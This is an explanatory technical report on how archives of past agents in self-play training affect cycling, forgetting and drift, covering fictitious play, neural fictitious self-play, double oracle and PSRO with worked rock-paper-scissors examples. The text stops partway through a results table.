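# Archives of past agents in self-play training and whether they prevent strategic drift

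## Why does an agent trained against itself go in circles or forget?

Self-play teaches a computer program a competitive game by having it play against copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a reward (here, the result of the game) and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. Self-play doesn't need expert games or a supply of increasingly strong opponents, because the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner. The backgammon program TD-Gammon became one of the world's best players this way in the early 1990s, and DeepMind's AlphaZero later used self-play to reach superhuman strength at chess and Go.

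In other games, the learner keeps beating its latest opponent without getting stronger overall, or it starts losing to opponents it used to beat. A common attempt to fix this is to save copies of the program during training and keep playing against them. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent uses to choose its actions. A *snapshot* is a copy of an agent that training never changes again, and an *archive* is a collection of snapshots used as opponents, partners or tests for later agents. *Latest-only self-play* is self-play with no archive, where the agent's only opponent is its current version.

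### The game theory in rock-paper-scissors

If a win at rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, whatever one player gains the other loses, which makes it a *zero-sum game*. A *best response* is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents, so the best response to a player who always shows rock is to always show paper. A *mixed strategy* gives each move a probability. If both players show each move with probability one third, neither can gain by changing only its own strategy, and a set of strategies with that property is a *Nash equilibrium*.

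*Exploitability* is the amount a worst-case opponent can win against a policy. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, compute it by having a best response play half its games in each seat and averaging its winnings. In rock-paper-scissors, always showing rock has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. A player who shows rock half the time and each other move a quarter of the time loses an average of a quarter of a point per game to an opponent who always shows paper. Showing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, as does every Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game.

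A game is *transitive* if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive, and most real games have both transitive and non-transitive elements. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proved that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game splits into a transitive part, where each agent has a rating and the higher rating wins, and a cyclic part, where every agent's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses to others. Chess and Go are close to transitive, according to *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022), while the strategy video game StarCraft II has a substantial cyclic part.

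### A run of latest-only self-play

Start with an agent that always shows rock, and let each new agent be the best response to the one before.

| Agent | Move | Result against the previous agent | Move that beats it | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rock | – | Paper | 1 |
| 1 | Paper | Win | Scissors | 1 |
| 2 | Scissors | Win | Rock | 1 |
| 3 | Rock | Win | Paper | 1 |

Agent 3 is identical to agent 0, even though every agent beat its predecessor in every game, and exploitability never changed. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute this problem to self-play's unstated assumption that an agent which beats the last version also beats all the versions before it. The assumption holds in a transitive game, so the agents improve. It fails here because agent 2 beats agent 1 but loses to agent 0.

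Real learners usually adjust their probabilities a little at a time rather than jumping to a best response, but small steps don't settle on the even mixture either. In rock-paper-scissors, the current policy is the even mixture plus a deviation (r, p, s) whose three numbers add up to zero. Against that policy, rock's expected score is s − p, paper's is r − s and scissors' is p − r. A simple gradient learner changes its policy by η times these scores. Because r(s − p) + p(r − s) + s(p − r) is always zero, the step is at right angles to the deviation, so it moves the policy around the equilibrium and not towards it. By Pythagoras, each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + 3η². With η at 0.1, one lap takes about 37 steps and ends about 1.7 times as far out as it began. The policy keeps spiralling outwards until the probability of some move reaches zero.

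Cheung and Piliouras (2019) proved a much more general result in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*. Their main case is multiplicative weights, a learning rule that adds up what each action has earned so far and plays actions in proportion to the exponential of that total. In zero-sum games, the resulting policies move away from the Nash equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability. The motion is also chaotic, in that two runs with nearly identical starting points separate exponentially fast. The result covers a wider family of learners that includes gradient descent, and it still holds when step sizes shrink slowly. The *average* of the policies over time does still approach equilibrium, and fictitious play depends on this fact.

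These theorems cover games small enough to write down as a table of payoffs, with learners that see exact payoffs, and deep networks satisfy neither condition. Rudolph and colleagues nonetheless cite the work to say that policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms behind most modern self-play, generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically on their own in zero-sum games. That seems a fair reading for plain versions of the algorithms, but it applies less to versions with an added stabilising term.

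### Three different failures

An agent that trains against only its latest version can lose progress in three ways, each with a different cause. This report calls all three *strategic drift*, and circling is one of them.

*Cycling* comes from the game itself. Agent 3 in the table chose rock because rock is the best reply to scissors, and a learner with perfect recall of every past match would have done the same. Training against frozen past opponents changes the reward. Suppose agent 2 must play agents 0 and 1 equally often. Scissors now beats paper and loses to rock, for an average of zero, while paper ties with itself and beats rock, for an average of one half, so the learner stays with paper. Once the archive holds all three moves in equal shares, every policy scores zero against it, and switching moves no longer increases the reward. Any single move can still be beaten, though, and the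 only safe policy is to choose among the three at random with equal probability.

*Forgetting* comes from the way the agent learns. *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) analyses a game made up of a series of challenges. At each one, the challenger moves to position A or B, and the responder has one correct reply to each. A responder who knows both replies at every challenge cannot lose. Suppose early opponents always choose A. The agent learns the reply, so the opponents switch to B, and the agent's network adjusts. Because the same weights produce both replies, this adjustment can ruin the reply at A. The game doesn't force this loss, since a single policy can answer both positions correctly. A lookup table with a separate entry for each position would have kept the old reply. Training against a frozen opponent that still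 chooses A makes the agent face that position again, and it loses games if it replies wrongly.

*Neutral drift* happens when opponents don't test part of what the agent has learned. If every opponent in the same game chooses B, position A never arises. Even if the agent uses the lookup table, so that nothing can be overwritten, random mutations during reproduction or noise in learning can change the entry for A without affecting any result. After long enough, that entry is arbitrary. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004), a thesis on populations that evolve against each other, describes an extreme form called disengagement, in which one side becomes so much stronger that every member of the other side loses every game. The scores then no longer separate better losers from worse ones, so selection stops and the losing population changes at random.

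Benford and Lehre's results suggest that drift can slow the search for perfect play. Their algorithm keeps a probability for each possible reply and samples new players from those probabilities. Until games depend on a reply, chance alone can make its probability drift towards zero or one. When they added a small random nudge back towards even odds, the average number of games needed to find perfect play fell from about 106,000 to about 55,000. The nudge also makes the players more varied, so stopping drift may not account for the whole reduction.

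Frozen opponents are a less certain remedy for drift than for the other two failures. An archived agent that chooses A protects the learner's reply to A from drift, but any number of archived agents that choose B will not. The strength of the archived opponents also matters. When a population is disengaged, an older, weaker opponent may restore a usable training signal, but an ancestor that every agent beats provides none.

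In practice, the three failures are hard to separate. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) links two of the causes, describing self-play as going in cycles when agents forget how to play their earlier versions. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) reports that early attempts to evolve competing robots consistently ended in endless loops, with the robots abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies. A robot that dropped a good strategy because a rival had countered it looks much like one whose controller lost the skill. One useful check is whether a single policy could beat both the old and new opponents, in which case the game did not force the loss.

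### Why the scores look fine

The easiest way to measure progress is the agent's win rate against its previous version. In the rock-paper-scissors run, this stays at 100 per cent forever, even though the agent is going in circles. It also doesn't detect forgetting or drift, because the previous version is usually not the opponent that would expose the lost skill.

Elo ratings, the system from chess, can also misrepresent a cycle, and how they do so depends on who plays whom. Each player has one number, and the difference between two numbers gives the predicted odds of a win, with 400 points meaning odds of ten to one. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that Elo remains popular in machine learning despite its known faults, both for game-playing agents and for the Chatbot Arena ranking of language models. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the favoured move wins 75 per cent of the time,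 if each agent plays only its predecessor, each generation gains about 191 points, and after three generations the original strategy returns with a rating 573 points higher. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that if everyone plays everyone, rock, paper and scissors all receive the same rating, so the predicted odds of every match are even.

The same paper reports a real cycle in Go. One variant of DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a second variant in 70 per cent of games, the second beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the first in 60 per cent. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Cycles can therefore occur among imperfect players even in a game with no hidden information, where *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, says that self-play provably converges to equilibrium. The paper also shows that adding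 many copies of an opponent that an agent beats inflates that agent's rating. The same could happen to a learner rated against an archive of near-identical snapshots.

Elo can misrank agents even when there is no cycle among them. Bertrand and colleagues describe three players, where the first narrowly beats the other two and the second beats the third by a wide margin. If, for example, the first wins 55 per cent of games against each rival and the second wins 95 per cent against the third, the first averages 55 per cent and the second 70 per cent, so Elo ranks the second higher. An agent that wins heavily against weak opponents can therefore outrank one that beats every opponent more often than not.

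Forgetting and neutral drift also don't show up in Elo ratings, because the ratings reflect only the matches that were played. If no opponent in the pool chooses position A, ruining the agent's reply at A doesn't change any rating.

Playing the current agent against its ancestors can reveal whether it is cycling or forgetting. Cartlidge's thesis describes a chart for this, the CIAO plot ("current individual against ancestral opponents"), which shades a grid by how each generation's best agent fares against the best of every earlier generation. Steady progress appears as a smooth gradient and cycling as diagonal bands, though the thesis also documents ambiguous patterns. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* distinguishes progress against current opponents, past opponents and all possible opponents. Even a perfect score on a CIAO plot shows only the second kind, so the paper uses opponents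 from separate training runs to estimate the third.

### An ancestor as opponent and an ancestor as anchor

A frozen policy can also steady training without playing any games. An *anchor* is a reference policy that the learner is penalized for moving away from. Rudolph and colleagues describe one such method, magnetic mirror descent, which picks the policy with the highest expected value after subtracting two penalties. One penalty grows with the policy's distance from the anchor, which they call the magnet, and the other with its distance from the learner's previous policy. Both distances are measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing probability distributions.

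A frozen policy can push a learner in opposite directions depending on whether it serves as an opponent or an anchor. If a snapshot always shows rock, playing against it rewards the learner for showing paper, while anchoring to it draws the learner towards rock, whether or not rock wins. An opponent can reveal a weakness and leaves the learner free to play in any way that beats it. An anchor restricts how the learner plays and reveals no weaknesses, but it can damp a spiral. In the gradient example above, the policy circles inwards if each step applies, along with the earnings, a pull towards the even mixture equal to a fifth of the current deviation from it.

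In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) taught miniature humanoid robots to play one-against-one soccer. They first trained two separate policies, one for getting up and one for scoring goals, and froze them. They then trained the full player against opponents drawn at random from its own early snapshots. During the same training, the player was penalised for straying from the get-up policy when it was on the ground and from the scoring policy when it was upright. Each penalty faded to zero once the player's expected return passed a set threshold. When the researchers removed these penalties and rewarded only goals, the robots learned to roll to the ball and knock it in with a leg. When the researchers added rewards for good movement and a penalty for lying on the ground to this goals-only setup, the robots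 got up and stood still.

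## Why does playing against the average of all past selves settle down?

Latest-only self-play cycles in rock-paper-scissors because each new agent is trained to beat only the agent before it. In *fictitious play*, each new strategy is a best response to the average of all the earlier ones. George W. Brown described it in an unpublished 1949 RAND Corporation report and a 1951 paper as a way to calculate how to play a zero-sum game. The average approaches equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, even when the individual strategies keep changing.

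### The algorithm

Two players play the same game over and over. Each starts with an arbitrary move and then repeats three steps:

1. Work out what share of the past rounds the opponent has spent on each move.
2. Choose the best response to that mixture.
3. Add the chosen move to one's own record.

Write b(s) for a player's move in round s, as a list with a 1 for the chosen move and a 0 for every other move. The player's average strategy after t rounds is

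x(t) = [b(1) + b(2) + … + b(t)] / t

and the next round changes it to

x(t + 1) = t/(t + 1) × x(t) + 1/(t + 1) × b(t + 1).

A new move therefore has a weight of one half in round 2 but one thousandth in round 1,000. The record works as an archive in which each snapshot is a single move and all snapshots count equally. A player plays the average strategy by drawing one snapshot at random before each game. In a symmetric game, two players who start the same way and break ties the same way will always make the same choices, so they can share one archive.

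Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown's players took turns, so the second player could respond to a record that included the first player's newest move. In most later work, both players choose at the same time.

### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

The archive starts with only rock. Each move's score is its total payoff against everything in the archive, so rock's score is the number of scissors minus the number of papers. The next agent plays the move with the highest score. If two moves tie, it plays the one that first entered the archive later or has not entered it yet. Dividing the highest score by the size of the archive gives a best response's payoff per game against the average.

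| Step | Move added | Rocks, papers, scissors in archive | Scores of rock, paper, scissors | Best-response payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | −1, 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 0, −1, 1 | 1/5 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1, −2, 1 | 1/6 |
| 7 | Scissors | 1, 2, 4 | 2, −3, 1 | 2/7 |

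At step 6, rock and scissors tie as best responses to the average. The tie goes to the newer move, so the seventh agent plays scissors again. This moves the average further from an even mix and raises the best-response payoff from 1/6 to 2/7. The average improves in the long run, but not at every step.

After the seventh agent, the next five agents play rock, the next six paper, the next seven scissors, the next eight rock and so on, with each run one agent longer than the last. At the end of the run of 100 scissors agents, the archive holds 5,047 snapshots, of which 32.7 per cent play rock, 33.3 per cent paper and 34.0 per cent scissors. The best response to this average is rock, which wins only 34/5,047, or about 0.007, points per game.

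The runs get longer because it takes more new moves to change the best response to a longer history. But they grow slowly enough that each one makes up a smaller share of the archive. When the latest run has length L, the archive holds about L²/2 snapshots, so the run is about 2/L of it. The highest score is about L/3, and dividing that by L²/2 gives a best-response payoff of about 0.47/√t after t steps.

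The newest agent, agent 5,048, always shows rock, so it is still as exploitable as any agent from latest-only self-play. The solution is the archive as a whole, so deploying only the final agent leaves out the solution.

Whether the runs keep lengthening depends on the tie rule. If ties always go to the move that the last agent did not play, the runs stop growing at three and the best-response payoff is exactly 1/t. If ties go to rock first, then paper, then scissors, the runs have lengths 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on (Wang, 2025, *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*). Under all of these rules, the average approaches one third for each move.

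### Robinson's theorem

Brown conjectured that his method would work in every two-player zero-sum game, and Robinson proved it in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951). As the number of rounds grows, the most either player could win against the other's average approaches the value of the game, which is the payoff the first player can guarantee with perfect play. The exploitability of the averages therefore goes to zero. The theorem holds whether the players take turns or choose simultaneously, and however they break ties. Robinson noted that taking turns seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

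Roughly, the average settles because fictitious play adds whatever strategy beats it, and later agents then learn to beat that strategy, so no weakness can persist. If paper does best against the current average, for example, the method keeps adding paper, which makes scissors more rewarding, until paper is no longer the best response.

This doesn't prove that the swings die out, and Robinson's proof needs two further facts. Robinson keeps a running total of what each move would have earned against the opponent's whole record. The gap is the first player's highest total minus the lowest total to which the second player could have held the first. The gap divided by the number of rounds measures how exploitable the two averages are together, so Robinson only needs to show that the gap grows more slowly than the number of rounds. He cuts the history into stretches of T rounds and considers two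 cases.

Suppose first that every move of both players was a best response at some point in the stretch of T rounds. Each move was then tied for best at most T rounds ago, so none can have fallen far behind. If no payoff in the game is larger than a, the gap at the end of the stretch is at most 4aT, no matter how long the players had been playing before it.

Now suppose some move was never a best response during the stretch. For those T rounds, the players behaved exactly as they would in a smaller game without that move. If the theorem holds for the smaller game and T is large enough, the gap grew by only a tiny fraction of T. The theorem is obvious when each player has only one move, so it extends to larger games one move at a time.

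The theorem allows the average to keep moving. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) proved that in some games with many equilibria, a player's average cannot settle on any one of them, whatever the tie rule. In one example, the first player is equally safe choosing the first of two moves with any probability between one quarter and three quarters. The average gets closer and closer to this safe range but keeps wandering. An archive can therefore keep changing its behaviour after its exploitability has become negligible.

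### How long it takes

Robinson's argument gives a very weak guarantee of speed. If the players have m and n moves, the gap per round after t rounds is at most a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)). With ten moves each, the exponent is −1/18, and halving this bound takes about 262,000 times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap shrinks as t^(−1/2) in every game, as it does in the hand-worked example. Halving the gap would then take only four times as many rounds.

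The conjecture has a strong form, which allows any choice among tied moves, and a weak form, which requires a consistent or random rule. In *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, Daskalakis and Pan (2014) disproved the strong form using a game in which the first player scores 1 if both players pick the same option out of n. If ties are always broken in the least helpful way, the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/n).

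Play converges much faster in the same game when ties are broken by a fixed order of preference. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, proved Karlin's rate for all games where the payoff is zero unless the two players' choices match. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, a 2026 paper on a variant of fictitious play, lists a generalisation of rock-paper-scissors as another class where the rate holds.

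Wang disproved the weak form with a game in which each player has ten moves. No ties occur after the first round, and the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3). Nine of the moves form three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long time before moving to the next, and the payoffs between copies cancel the progress, so each copy effectively starts over on every visit.

In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then showed that this slowness has no limit. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round. With 76 moves per player (k = 8), halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. They developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini, and a computer-checked proof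 in Lean confirms it. It remains open how slow convergence can be in a game of a given size under a fixed tie rule, and which features of a game guarantee Karlin's rate.

Mathematicians constructed these worst cases deliberately, and experiments had long suggested that Karlin's rate was typical. Even that rate requires a lot of computation in deep reinforcement learning, though. Another round takes almost no computation when the game is a small table of payoffs, but an archive of 5,047 agents is infeasible when each snapshot requires a full training run. The theory also assumes exact best responses, which neural networks don't provide.

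### A game in which the average never settles

Robinson's theorem applies only to zero-sum games. *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (Shapley, 1964) gives a simple game in which fictitious play fails to settle down. Each player picks 1, 2 or 3. The first player scores 1 if the numbers match. The second scores 1 if their number is one below the first player's, with 3 counting as one below 1. Otherwise, a player scores 0. At the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time.

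Suppose both players start by playing 1. The first player scores and has no reason to change. The second player soon switches to 3, which scores against 1. Once the second player's record contains enough 3s, the first player switches to 3 as well. The same pattern then takes both players to 2 and back to 1.

The order of play resembles rock-paper-scissors, but the runs grow much faster. Each run eventually lasts about 1.466 times as long as the one before, a factor that solves θ³ − θ² = 1. A full cycle has six runs, so it takes about ten times as long as the previous cycle. When a run ends, it makes up almost a third of the history, however long that history is. The averages therefore keep swinging around the equilibrium at a distance that doesn't shrink to zero. Adding more snapshots doesn't help, and Shapley showed that this failure to converge doesn't depend on the exact payoffs or the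 tie rule.

Remembering all past moves is a proven remedy for cycling in two-player zero-sum games, but it can hurt players in other games. Fictitious play converges in some games that are not zero-sum, including those where both players always receive the same payoff. But in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, Foster and Young found coordination games in which it fails to converge and in which players do better if they eventually forget old moves and occasionally act at random.

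### From single moves to whole games

A poker player must decide what to do with every hand after every sequence of bets. If we treated poker like rock-paper-scissors, each "move" would have to be a complete plan for all of these situations. With three options in each of 100 situations, there are 3¹⁰⁰ plans, too many to list. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) introduced a way to run fictitious play without listing them.

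They first had to work out how to average two policies. Suppose snapshot A always plays on to a certain decision and bets there, while snapshot B reaches that decision in one game out of ten and folds. If a player picks one of the two at random before each game, ten out of every eleven arrivals at this decision belong to A, so an opponent sees a bet 91 per cent of the time. Averaging the two policies' probabilities directly gives 50 per cent, which is wrong. The correct average weights each policy by how likely its own earlier choices are to lead to the decision:

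probability of action a at decision s ∝ w₁ × reach₁(s) × π₁(a at s) + w₂ × reach₂(s) × π₂(a at s)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two policies, and π₁ and π₂ are their action probabilities. If players remember everything they have seen and done, no opponent can distinguish the combined policy from a random draw from the archive, so it can replace the whole archive as an opponent, at least when the averaging is exact.

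Heinrich and colleagues compared the two ways of averaging in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. They ran each method for 400,000 iterations and repeated the experiment five times. Direct averaging gave noisy results, while the version weighted by reach came much closer to equilibrium every time.

This exact version must examine every state of the game at every iteration. The paper's second algorithm, *fictitious self-play*, learns from sampled games instead and gives each agent two memories. The first stores experience against opponents who mostly follow their average policies, and the agent uses it to learn an approximate best response by reinforcement learning. The second stores the agent's own behaviour, which the agent imitates to learn its average policy.

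The agent doesn't need to learn each best response from scratch, because the average changes little between iterations. If the agent's response falls short of the best possible payoff against the current average by ε, and the next update gives the newest policy a weight of α, the shortfall against the new average is at most ε + α(R − ε), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. When α is one thousandth, the shortfall grows by at most a thousandth of R.

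Sampling helped in larger games. With 300 seconds of training, the exact method did clearly better in six-card Leduc hold'em, but fictitious self-play learned faster when the deck had 60 cards. In a version of the last betting round of Texas hold'em, where the players began with realistic beliefs about each other's cards, fictitious self-play reached an exploitability of 0.11 in 30 seconds, while the exact method was still above 0.26 after 300. The paper couldn't prove that a fixed amount of learning per iteration is enough, because the convergence theory allows imperfect best responses only if the errors eventually vanish.

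### One network in place of an archive

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, replaced the tables of fictitious self-play with neural networks. In their method, *neural fictitious self-play*, each agent has two:

- The best-response network estimates the value of each action and learns by reinforcement learning from recent games.
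- The averaging network learns to imitate everything the best-response network has done since training began.

In their experiments, the agent followed its best-response network 10 per cent of the time and its averaging network otherwise. It needs both because the agents would produce no new best-response behaviour to record if they all played only their averages. Playing only best responses would mean facing one another's latest policies again.

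The agent records a situation and the action taken only when it is following the best-response network. These records go into a *reservoir*, a fixed-size memory that gives every record so far an equal chance of being kept. If the reservoir has room for 2 million records, the first 2 million all go in. After that, record number t enters with probability 2 million/t and replaces a randomly chosen older one. Once the agent has produced 20 million records, each has a one-in-ten chance of being in memory, whether it comes from the first hour of training or the last. This reproduces the equal weights in Brown's average without saving any earlier agents.

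Heinrich and Silver tested how much the distant past matters by replacing the reservoir in Leduc hold'em with a sliding window, which keeps only the latest records. The agent approached equilibrium with the reservoir but diverged with the window. With a reservoir that favoured recent records, learning was noisy but still worked, and they chose that kind of memory for the much larger game of Limit Texas hold'em. So the agent needed some memory of its distant past, but equal weights were not essential in practice.

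Heinrich and Silver also had agents play only their best responses while a network recorded their average behaviour without influencing play. The agents therefore never trained against the average, and it did not approach equilibrium. Heinrich and Silver attribute this to the training data, which came from a narrow range of situations when agents no longer played their slowly changing averages.

Neural fictitious self-play is simpler to run than an archive of whole agents, because nobody has to decide when to save a snapshot and the agent can play its average with one network. It doesn't necessarily use less storage, though. In Limit Texas hold'em, the reservoir held 30 million records, each describing a situation with 288 numbers. Even at one bit per number, this takes about a gigabyte, enough to store roughly 140 copies of the network.

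The reservoir also records only what earlier agents did in the situations they met, not what they would have done elsewhere. If the learner later discovers a line of play that leads to new situations, a frozen snapshot can still respond as the earlier agent would have, while the averaging network has to extrapolate. The averaging network can also forget old behaviour or reproduce it inaccurately.

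Heinrich and Silver also raise a concern about small archives. They discuss Poker-CNN, a poker program that trained against a small number of stored strategies and replaced them during training. They argue that each replacement resembles a large step in the average. In their own experiments with exact best responses, large constant steps left the average stuck well short of equilibrium. Their argument is by analogy, because they didn't test an archive of whole agents.

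Storing whole agents also lets a researcher change how much each one counts later. Fictitious play gives a weak early snapshot the same weight as a strong recent one, and a network trained to imitate that average has already blended the two. If the snapshots are kept separate, the researcher can play them against one another and recalculate how often each should appear, as in policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

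## How can past agents be weighted by what they are worth?

Fictitious play gives every snapshot the same weight, so its rock-paper-scissors archive still had a small weakness after 5,047 agents. Three snapshots, one for each move, would have been enough to remove it if each played a third of the time. The *double oracle* algorithm finds such weights by treating the archived strategies as the moves of a smaller game and solving that game. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) does the same with neural networks. An oracle here is a procedure that returns a best response.

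### Double oracle

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, developed double oracle to plan a robot's route past hidden sensors. The robot has to reach a goal while spending as little time as possible in view, and an opponent chooses where to put the sensors. Neither side sees the other's choice, so the safest plan is usually a mixture of routes. A map with thousands of squares has far too many routes to list in a payoff table. But for any given probabilities of the sensor placements, a standard shortest-path program can find the best route. The algorithm uses this as follows:

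1. Give each side one arbitrary strategy.
2. Solve the small game in which each side can use only the strategies found so far. This gives a mixture for each side.
3. Search the full game for each side's best response to the other side's mixture.
4. Add both responses to the small game and return to step 2. Stop when neither response is new.

When the algorithm stops, neither side has a better reply in the full game, so the two mixtures are a Nash equilibrium. It must stop because the game has a finite number of strategies and every round before the last adds at least one, though in the worst case it adds them all.

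In practice, the robot planner needed very few strategies. On a grid of 135 by 113 squares with 92 possible sensor placements, double oracle finished in 18 seconds, after 30 rounds. Solving the whole game directly took almost two and a half hours, partly because the computer ran low on memory. On the smallest problem, double oracle took 2 seconds and the direct method took 57. Good mixtures can also be small. In one solution, four of the 32 possible sensor placements had 99 per cent of the probability.

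### Rock-paper-scissors with three snapshots

The two players again share one archive. The full payoff table, with scores for the player choosing the row, is:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

An archive that contains only rock has a payoff table with one entry, the 0 in the top left corner. Adding paper extends the table to the first two rows and columns, and adding scissors completes it.

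| Archive | Nash weights | Best response | Exploitability of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | 0, 1 | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Nothing gains | 0 |

In the second round, paper gets all the weight because it never does worse than rock within the small game. In the third, a mixture with shares r, p and s earns p − s against rock, s − r against paper and r − p against scissors. These three scores add up to zero, so the lowest can't be above zero, and it reaches zero only when all three shares are equal. *Turing Learning with Nash Memory* (Wang, 2017) explains how a computer can find the weights for larger tables by linear programming. The program finds the mixture with the highest guaranteed score v, meaning that the mixture earns at least v against every strategy in the table.

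Rock has zero weight in the second round and a third of the weight in the next. If the algorithm deleted every snapshot with zero weight, it would drop rock, add scissors, drop paper because scissors beats it, and then add rock again, repeating the cycle of latest-only self-play. The archive therefore has to keep snapshots that the current mixture doesn't use.

Nash weights also don't rank snapshots by strength. Suppose a win with rock is worth 2 points and other wins are still worth 1. Rock now has the best average score against an equal mixture of the three moves. But the Nash mixture gives the most weight to paper, one half, because paper beats rock. Rock and scissors get one quarter each.

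### From double oracle to PSRO

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted double oracle to games that are too complicated for exact payoffs or exact best responses. In PSRO, the archive starts with a policy that acts at random, and each round has four steps:

1. Play the archived policies against one another and enter their average scores in a payoff table. After the first round, only pairings that involve a new policy are missing.
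2. Use the table to choose a *meta-strategy*, the probabilities with which the archived policies will play.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the meta-strategy, with a new draw for each game.
4. Freeze the new policy and add it to the archive.

The opponents are frozen, so the learner in step 3 faces a problem that doesn't change as it learns, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can handle it.

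Lanctot and colleagues point out that several older methods are versions of PSRO with different rules for step 2. Putting all the weight on the newest snapshot gives *iterated best response*, the method that cycled in rock-paper-scissors. Equal weights give fictitious play, and Nash weights give double oracle. The table applies each rule to an archive from the earlier run of fictitious play. The archive has one snapshot that plays rock, two that play paper and two that play scissors, and the newest plays scissors.

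| Rule for the weights | Total weight on rock, paper, scissors | Next agent | Best-response payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only (iterated best response) | 0, 0, 1 | Rock | 1 |
| Equal (fictitious play) | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | Scissors | 1/5 |
| Nash (double oracle) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Nothing gains | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, equal weights count paper twice if two snapshots play it, while Nash weights give each move a third in total, however many copies the archive contains. The solution is the mixture of agents rather than the newest one, as in fictitious play.

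Reinforcement learning may fail to find a best response, which weakens double oracle's guarantee. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) state in their survey, *Policy Space Response Oracles*, that PSRO with Nash weights converges in finite games if training has some chance of finding a better response whenever one exists. In a large game, researchers usually have to stop when training no longer finds an improvement, but a longer or better training run might still find a weakness in the mixture.

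### Why PSRO also uses low-weight snapshots

With pure Nash weights, a learner may meet only a few members of the archive. In the second round of rock-paper-scissors, for example, it would meet only paper. In a larger game, the snapshots with zero weight may be the only ones that lead to certain positions, so the new policy gets no practice there. Lanctot and colleagues give this as a reason to have the learner play every member of the archive at least occasionally. They also warn that in games with more than two players or partly shared interests, Nash weights can prepare a policy for one equilibrium when its future partners or opponents follow another.

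Their main solver, *projected replicator dynamics*, adjusts the weights gradually. At each step, it changes the weight of policy k in proportion to

weight of k × (score of k − average score of the mixture)

so policies that score above average gain weight. It then applies a minimum weight of γ/(K + 1), where K is the number of archived policies and the extra 1 stands for the policy in training. With nine archived policies and γ at 0.4, every policy plays at least 4 per cent of the time. In Leduc hold'em, 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability of the values they tried, while 0.1 was best for winning against fixed opponents.

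Too much exploration can slow the search for new strategies. In the second round of rock-paper-scissors, scissors is the best response as long as rock plays less than a third of the games. Above a third, paper does better, so the next training run would produce a second paper player instead of the missing scissors player.

The survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues describes several other ways to avoid relying on an exact equilibrium of a small, incomplete archive. One mixes the current weights with those from earlier rounds. Another stops the solver early, once no archived policy could gain more than a set amount against the mixture.

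### Agents that play well only with their training partners

Two agents that learn only from each other can adapt so closely to each other's habits that they do badly with anyone else. The 2017 paper's main experiments tested for this problem rather than for cycling. Lanctot and colleagues repeated the same training with different random seeds, then paired the first player from one run with the second player from another. If the original pairs score an average of D points between them and the new pairs score O, the proportional loss is (D − O)/D.

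The experiments used a laser tag game in which each player sees only part of a grid and scores a point by hitting the other player twice with a beam. In the comparison condition, *independent learning*, two agents trained against each other while both kept changing. Successive maps were larger and hid more of the other player's movements.

| Map | Independent learning: original pairs, new pairs | Loss | PSRO variant: original pairs, new pairs | Loss |
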